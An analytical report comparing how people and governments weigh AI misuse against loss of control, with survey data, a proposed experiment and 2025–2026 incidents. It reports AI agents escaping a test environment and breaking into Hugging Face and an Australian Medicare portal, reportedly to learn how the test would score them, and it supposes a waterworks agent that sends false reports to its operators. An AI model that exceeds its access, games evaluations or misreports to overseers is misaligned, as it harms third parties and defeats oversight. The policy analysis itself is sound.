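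Forced choices don't solve the problem, because the answer depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked voters twice about the same ban on local data centres. The ban was chosen by 57 per cent when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but by only 38 per cent when the alternative was data centres with safety rules. Likewise, a poll that compared loss of control with a mild form of misuse, such as spam, would produce a different winner from one that compared it with biological weapons.

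In another forced choice, 78 per cent preferred mandatory safety standards and 8 per cent preferred no regulation. The standards would stop people from using AI to make biological weapons *and* stop AI from evading human control, so someone worried about either danger had a reason to choose them. A questionnaire from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) also raised both dangers. It described AI falling "into the hands of bad actors", then AI that humans could no longer control, as concerns people have raised. Majorities of both parties among its 1,202 respondents then favoured five proposals to regulate AI, but we can't tell which concern persuaded them.

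### Why none of the rankings isolates intent

Misuse and loss of control differ in too many ways for a ranking to show why people put one above the other. Those who rank misuse first may expect it to be more likely or more deadly. The practitioners gave a probability for AI operating outside human control, but the report contains no comparable probability for a hostile attack, so we can't check whether those who ranked misuse first thought it more likely.

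Misuse may also seem more imminent than loss of control. Of the 25 practitioners who answered the section on chemical and biological weapons, 70 per cent thought AI already increased the risk of biological weapons or would do so within three years. The median forecast for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032. An official who deals with the most imminent danger first would rank misuse higher even if both dangers were equally bad.

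Views about who is responsible for each risk may also affect the rankings. It is national security officials' job to stop hostile states, while AI developers have more control over how their own systems behave. Friedman found that Americans give higher priority to risks they consider the government's responsibility. The practitioners were also asked specifically about threats to *national security*, a phrase that suggests an enemy.

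Suppose an official estimates that misuse has a 10 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people over the next five years, and that loss of control has a 5 per cent chance of killing 4,000. Her agency can remove 20 per cent of the first risk but only 2 per cent of the second.

| | Expected deaths | Share her agency can prevent | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 | 20% | 20 |
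| Loss of control | 0.05 × 4,000 = 200 | 2% | 4 |

She considers loss of control twice as dangerous as misuse and puts no extra weight on intent, yet it makes sense for her to work on misuse first. If a survey recorded only that ranking, her answer would match that of a colleague who does put extra weight on intent.

### An experiment with equal harms

None of these surveys held an AI harm fixed and varied only its cause. An experiment could do this by having an AI agent run the valves at a city's waterworks. In every version of the story, the agent releases chlorine gas one night and 50 people die. Each participant reads one of these explanations:

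| Version | Why the agent opened the valve |
|---|---|
| Foreign attack | A hostile government's hackers instructed it to |
| Domestic attack | A local criminal instructed it to |
| Open loss of control | It was pursuing a production target in a way nobody had foreseen, and its logs showed what it was doing |
| Concealed loss of control | The same, but it had also sent its operators false reports |
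| Ordinary fault | A worn sensor gave it a wrong reading |

The rest of the story, including the agency in charge and the amount of warning, has to be the same. Investigators put the chance of another such release next year at 1 in 100 and say a new safeguard would halve it. The safeguard would therefore save an expected 0.01 × 50 × 0.5 = 0.25 lives, worth $1.75 million at the usual $7 million per life.

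The researchers would measure several reactions separately. Participants would estimate the total financial damage, as in Ames and Fiske's river experiment, rate how much blame and punishment is due, and state the most the city should pay for the safeguard. They would also give their own estimate of the chance of another release, to show whether they believe the 1 in 100 figure. Finally, they would each divide a fixed budget between two waterworks with different explanations, to show whether a forced choice changes the ranking.

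If people believed the odds were the same and reported the same damage, but would pay more after the domestic attack than after the open loss of control, the difference would reflect the extra weight they give to intent. If their damage totals also differed, harm magnification could explain part of it. If they would pay still more after the foreign attack, that would suggest rivalry between countries matters too, since both attacks are deliberate.

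The study includes two versions of loss of control because people may not see a runaway AI as an accident. They might see an agent that sends false reports as an enemy, even though no human wanted anyone to die. Participants should therefore also say whether anyone or anything meant the gas to escape. If they treat the concealed loss of control like an attack, extra weight on intent could make people more concerned about some losses of control. The usual worry that it diverts attention to human adversaries would then be partly wrong.

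The experiment would need a large sample. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two versions, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each version needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

participants. A small difference of 0.2 standard deviations requires 392 people per version, or 1,960 for all five. With 111 practitioners split between two versions, the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.53. It took 350 invitations and a $150 payment for each completed survey to get those 111, so the full experiment would have to use members of the public, with officials reading perhaps just the domestic attack and the open loss of control.

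## Government responses to hostile AI use and to AI agents acting without authorisation, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, governments published priorities for AI and dealt with two kinds of intrusion: foreign hackers using an AI model to break into organisations, and a developer's own AI agents entering outside computer systems without permission. The published priorities emphasise hostile use, but governments seem to have responded more strongly in public to the agents, including with plans for a new regulator after an intrusion that did very little damage.

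### Official priorities

The US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, ranked the dangers most bluntly. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, it told its staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The memo does not define *alignment*, which usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* interprets the word in this sense and reports that a later US Navy strategy repeats the trade-off.

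Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who issued the memo, wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. He ordered the creation of a board that can waive any requirement Congress has not written into law, and told officials to approach risk "as if we were at war". Officials must report monthly on how fast they deploy AI. The public part of the memo requires no comparable report on malfunctions, and only its sentence about alignment comes close to addressing loss of control.

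This ranking doesn't have to come from giving intent extra weight. If an enemy with better AI might win a war, a few months' delay could lead to more deaths than a faulty system would. But Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk. He also applied the same rule to office software and to agents that help commanders plan and carry out strikes, although a fault in those agents could do far more harm. Most of the national security practitioners surveyed later that year were more cautious.

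Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute in 2023 and removed "safety" from its name in 2025. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, recalled that the British institute's original concerns included chemical and biological weapons made with AI and humanity losing control of the technology. On 14 February 2025 it became the AI Security Institute and gained a team on criminal misuse. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quoted the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promising protection from "those who would look to use this technology against us", but nobody quoted in it mentioned loss of control.

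Ten days later, Kyle took a broader view in a letter to the MP who chairs the Commons science committee. He cited an international scientific report on the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and wrote that "we cannot afford to ignore them" (Kyle, 2025). He had said in the press release that the institute's work would not change. The new name therefore reflects how ministers wanted to present the institute more than what its staff do.

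The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) requires the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and to check adversaries' AI systems for "covert, malicious behavior". It does not require the same check for American systems, or mention loss of control. However, the department also wanted the centre to identify threats within both American and foreign systems, and these could include an agent that escapes its operators' control.

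The word "demonstrable" suggests another reason for putting misuse first. By mid-2025 criminals had already used AI to help them hack, whereas harm from loss of control was mostly a forecast. An official who wanted evidence before acting would have started with misuse, whatever they thought of intent, though the incidents of 2026 weakened that reason.

### The espionage campaign

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Anthropic's Claude model to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them and took private data. Anthropic gave no estimate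 of the financial loss. Humans chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each operation, while the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after it first noticed the activity. Later that month the chair of the US House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify about the campaign.

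Governments have also issued a good deal of advice about AI-assisted hacking. Defence Connect's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* lists steps that the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) want organisations to take, such as repairing known weaknesses faster and dealing with outdated systems. An advisory under Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework tells government bodies to apply basic security measures consistently. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* recommends making a named executive accountable for attackers' use of AI and for the organisation's own use of it. Because this advice is about hostile AI in general, we can't count it as a reply to the 2025 campaign.

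Lawmakers have sometimes reacted to misuse before it caused any harm. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested whether four popular chatbots would help someone plan a terrorist attack, and all four eventually produced useful information. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the tests, then planned hearings and called for legislation. OpenAI replied that the testers had used an older version of ChatGPT.

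### The Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions

In July 2026, OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, according to a technical report OpenAI published in August. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' reasoning. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test would score them.

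Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on 10 September that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. In a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Hawley cited "new, disturbing evidence" (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also called the company's leadership decisions "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

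Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September and suggested that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. He said Altman had declined to appear. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that an advocacy group had sued OpenAI in California the day before the hearing. The group wanted a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and did not ask for money. OpenAI said the lawsuit had no merit but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

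An intrusion in Australia happened a month before the one at Hugging Face but took much longer to come to light. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had assigned it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes the non-public material the agent reached as aggregate statistics and internal file names. The portal holds no private information about individuals.

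OpenAI found the intrusion in August while reviewing past activity by its models. On 10 September it emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts this at 84 days after the intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports, based on emails tabled in parliament, that staff took almost 36 hours to see the message and that the prime minister's office did not hear of it for nine days.

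Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman about the delay and set up a taskforce. In October, OpenAI told a parliamentary inquiry that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* describes plans for legislation in 2027 and for an AI regulator that could impose significant penalties.

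Some of this is less definite than the headlines suggest. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting of incidents, but according to the text in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the government need only "consider" it. The government has not published the review's findings. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

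| | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human intent to break in** | Yes | None known | None known |
| **Known damage** | Private data taken from a few of about 30 targets | Unauthorised access to company systems | Statistics and file names seen, with no evidence of access to patient records |
| **Delay** | About two months from detection to publication | Three days from the end of the attack to disclosure by the victim | 84 days from the intrusion to the first notice |
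| **Who responded** | Anthropic, a US House committee | A US senator and his subcommittee, an advocacy group | Australia's prime minister, a taskforce, parliament |
| **What followed** | Banned accounts, a request to testify | An inquiry, a hearing, a lawsuit | A review, planned laws and a planned regulator |

### Other explanations for the responses

The Medicare case led a government to plan new laws, but the espionage campaign did not, even though it was deliberate, apparently sponsored by a rival state, and did more known damage. That is not what we would expect if officials reacted mainly to intent. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, citing the BBC, reports that OpenAI, the agent's developer, also postponed a new model over safety concerns days after the Australian disclosure. Unintended harm can therefore get serious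 attention, but the three incidents differ in too many ways to show how much intent matters.

New laws are a poor measure of concern, partly because deliberate hacking is already a crime. To punish foreign hackers, a government has to catch them, and a new offence would do little to help. But when an agent breaks in without any human intending it, prosecutors may have nobody to charge. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese gave no direct answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. Australian ministers could therefore have thought espionage much worse and still had more reason to legislate about agents.

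Jurisdiction also affects the response, because Australia can fine a company that wants to do business there but not a foreign intelligence service. Governments may answer spying with sanctions or secret operations, so the public record could understate the response to the 2025 campaign. Australia was also clearly the victim of the Medicare intrusion, whereas Anthropic did not name the organisations or governments that the hackers targeted in that campaign.

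Albanese called the direct implications of the intrusion "minor", so the size of the damage does not explain the Australian response well. He added that an incident elsewhere might be more serious. The intrusion had signal potential, because an agent that enters a statistics portal to finish a research task might enter a hospital's system for the same reason.

Part of the anger was about the delay. OpenAI knew of the intrusion for about four weeks before it told anyone in Australia, and it then wrote to a mailbox meant for the public. Officials might have been much calmer about the same intrusion if the company had telephoned them the next day. OpenAI controlled the disclosure even if it did not control the agent's behaviour, so at least some of the blame was for something people at the company chose to do.

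Commercial interests favour different responses. A company gains more from exposing hackers it has caught than from publicising its own failures, and Anthropic presented the espionage campaign partly as a reason to use AI for defence. Governments want investment from the companies they regulate. Britain renamed its institute on the day it announced a partnership with Anthropic. Australia was already in a dispute with OpenAI and Anthropic over copyright, which may have made its ministers more willing to be tough. But both companies told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches, so the government risked little by proposing it.

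Rivalry with China still strongly influences American politics. At Hawley's hearing about runaway agents, senators disagreed over whether slowing AI development would give China the lead. On 3 December 2026, senators of both parties attacked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, over advanced chips that were reaching China. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) describes that session and a long closed meeting with House leaders two days earlier. The senators mostly feared that a rival would gain an advantage in the future.

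But they were angry at an American company that they thought had been careless. The committee's chairman told Huang that if he had endangered national security, "wittingly or unwittingly", he could either help to clean up or help to cover up. The Nvidia case therefore involves both a hostile rival and a possible breach of trust at home, and either could explain the anger.

### Faulty products and hostile agents

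The public may see the agents' intrusions as intentional, although the comparison so far has treated them as unintended because no human at OpenAI wanted them. Officials used the language of crime. According to Bot Mutiny, the Australian government's release described "a rogue AI agent" that had "infiltrated" its websites. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles told reporters the AI had "scaled the fence". Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

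Albanese followed this with "if you like", which suggests that he meant it loosely, as people do when they say that a car refuses to start. Other officials spoke of AI as a dangerous possession. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, likened it to a gun when he said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Hawley compared the developer's duty to that of a customer who breaks something in a shop. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend", which leaves open whether anything else intended them.

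Experiments give a better idea of what people believe. In a 2012 study by the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues, 40 undergraduates played a game with a humanoid robot, which misjudged their score and cost them a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65 per cent held the robot at least somewhat accountable. On average, participants held it less accountable than they would a person but more than a vending machine.

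Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer tested intent more directly in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021). Their 513 participants read about a human, a group such as a company, or an AI-controlled robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm. Participants gave all three fairly similar ratings for blame, wrongness, recklessness and the desire to do harm. They were mostly unwilling to say that the robot "knew" the risk only in a figurative sense, even when given the chance.

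People blamed the robot less when harm followed than when it did not, whereas Cushman found that bad outcomes increase punishment. Stuart and Kneer suggested that once somebody has been hurt, people may worry that blaming a machine will let the responsible humans off.

In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues used dozens of stories to compare reactions to humans and machines. They randomly assigned participants to read that either a person or a machine had done the same thing. They concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. This is hard to reconcile with Stuart and Kneer's finding that people readily see a robot as reckless. The stories may explain the difference. Stuart and Kneer's robot knew about the risk, whereas people who are not told what a machine knew may have little but the result to judge it by.

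Blame also depends on which humans were involved. In a 2020 study, Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people who was to blame when a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. If only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had, people blamed the machine less than they would have blamed a human in its place. This fits the usual reading of the espionage campaign, in which the AI did most of the work but the hackers were blamed.

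These experiments used robots and cars, not an agent like OpenAI's, whose developers can inspect records of its reasoning. But they suggest that people have no fixed view of a misbehaving machine. Describing what it "knew" or "wanted" can make it seem more like a person, and people may blame it less when a careless human is also present.

If people see the agent as hostile, they may overestimate the damage, as Ames and Fiske's participants did when a man diverted a river. If they see it as a faulty product, they should estimate the damage fairly accurately, unless they want to blame the developer. Hawley evidently wanted to blame OpenAI's leaders, but for recklessness. Ames and Fiske compared deliberate harm with unintended harm, so their experiments do not show whether people also overestimate damage caused by recklessness.

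Suppose that everybody exaggerates a foreign attack by a factor of 1.8, roughly as in the river experiment. After an agent does the same damage, a share p of the public thinks it meant harm and exaggerates by the same factor, while everyone else judges correctly. The average estimate of the agent's damage, as a multiple of the true figure, is

1.8p + (1 − p) = 1 + 0.8p

If nobody thinks the agent meant harm, the foreign attack looks 1.8 times as bad as the agent's damage. If half of people think it did, the agent's damage looks 1.4 times its true size, so the foreign attack looks only about 1.3 times as bad. If everyone thinks it did, the two look equally bad. The pattern would be the same with a factor other than 1.8.

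Betrayal aversion works differently because, as with the dangerous airbag, it depends on earlier trust and does not require intent. A hospital that relied on an AI agent to guard its records could react just as strongly to a bug as to apparent malice. Putting the two effects together gives these predictions:

| How people see the incident | Harm magnification | Betrayal aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign hackers use an AI model | Likely | Little, unless people had relied on the developer's safeguards |
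| An agent nobody relied on seems hostile | Likely | Little |
| A trusted agent seems to turn on its users | Likely | Likely |
| A trusted product fails | Little, unless people blame the developer | Likely |

The late notice of the Medicare intrusion is a better example of betrayal than the intrusion itself. Governments depend on AI companies to warn them about incidents that nobody else may have detected, whereas Australians had not relied on OpenAI's agent to protect their data. Albanese told Altman of his "disappointment" about the delay, and people seldom use that word about an enemy.

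How people see an agent also affects what they ask for. People who see a faulty product will probably want the company to repair it and pay for the damage, while people who see a hostile agent may want better defences against it and think less about who built it. Australia's proposed "failure to prevent" offence would apply if a model engaged in harmful conduct and the company responsible for developing it had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. A court could judge the company's precautions without deciding whether the model meant any harm.
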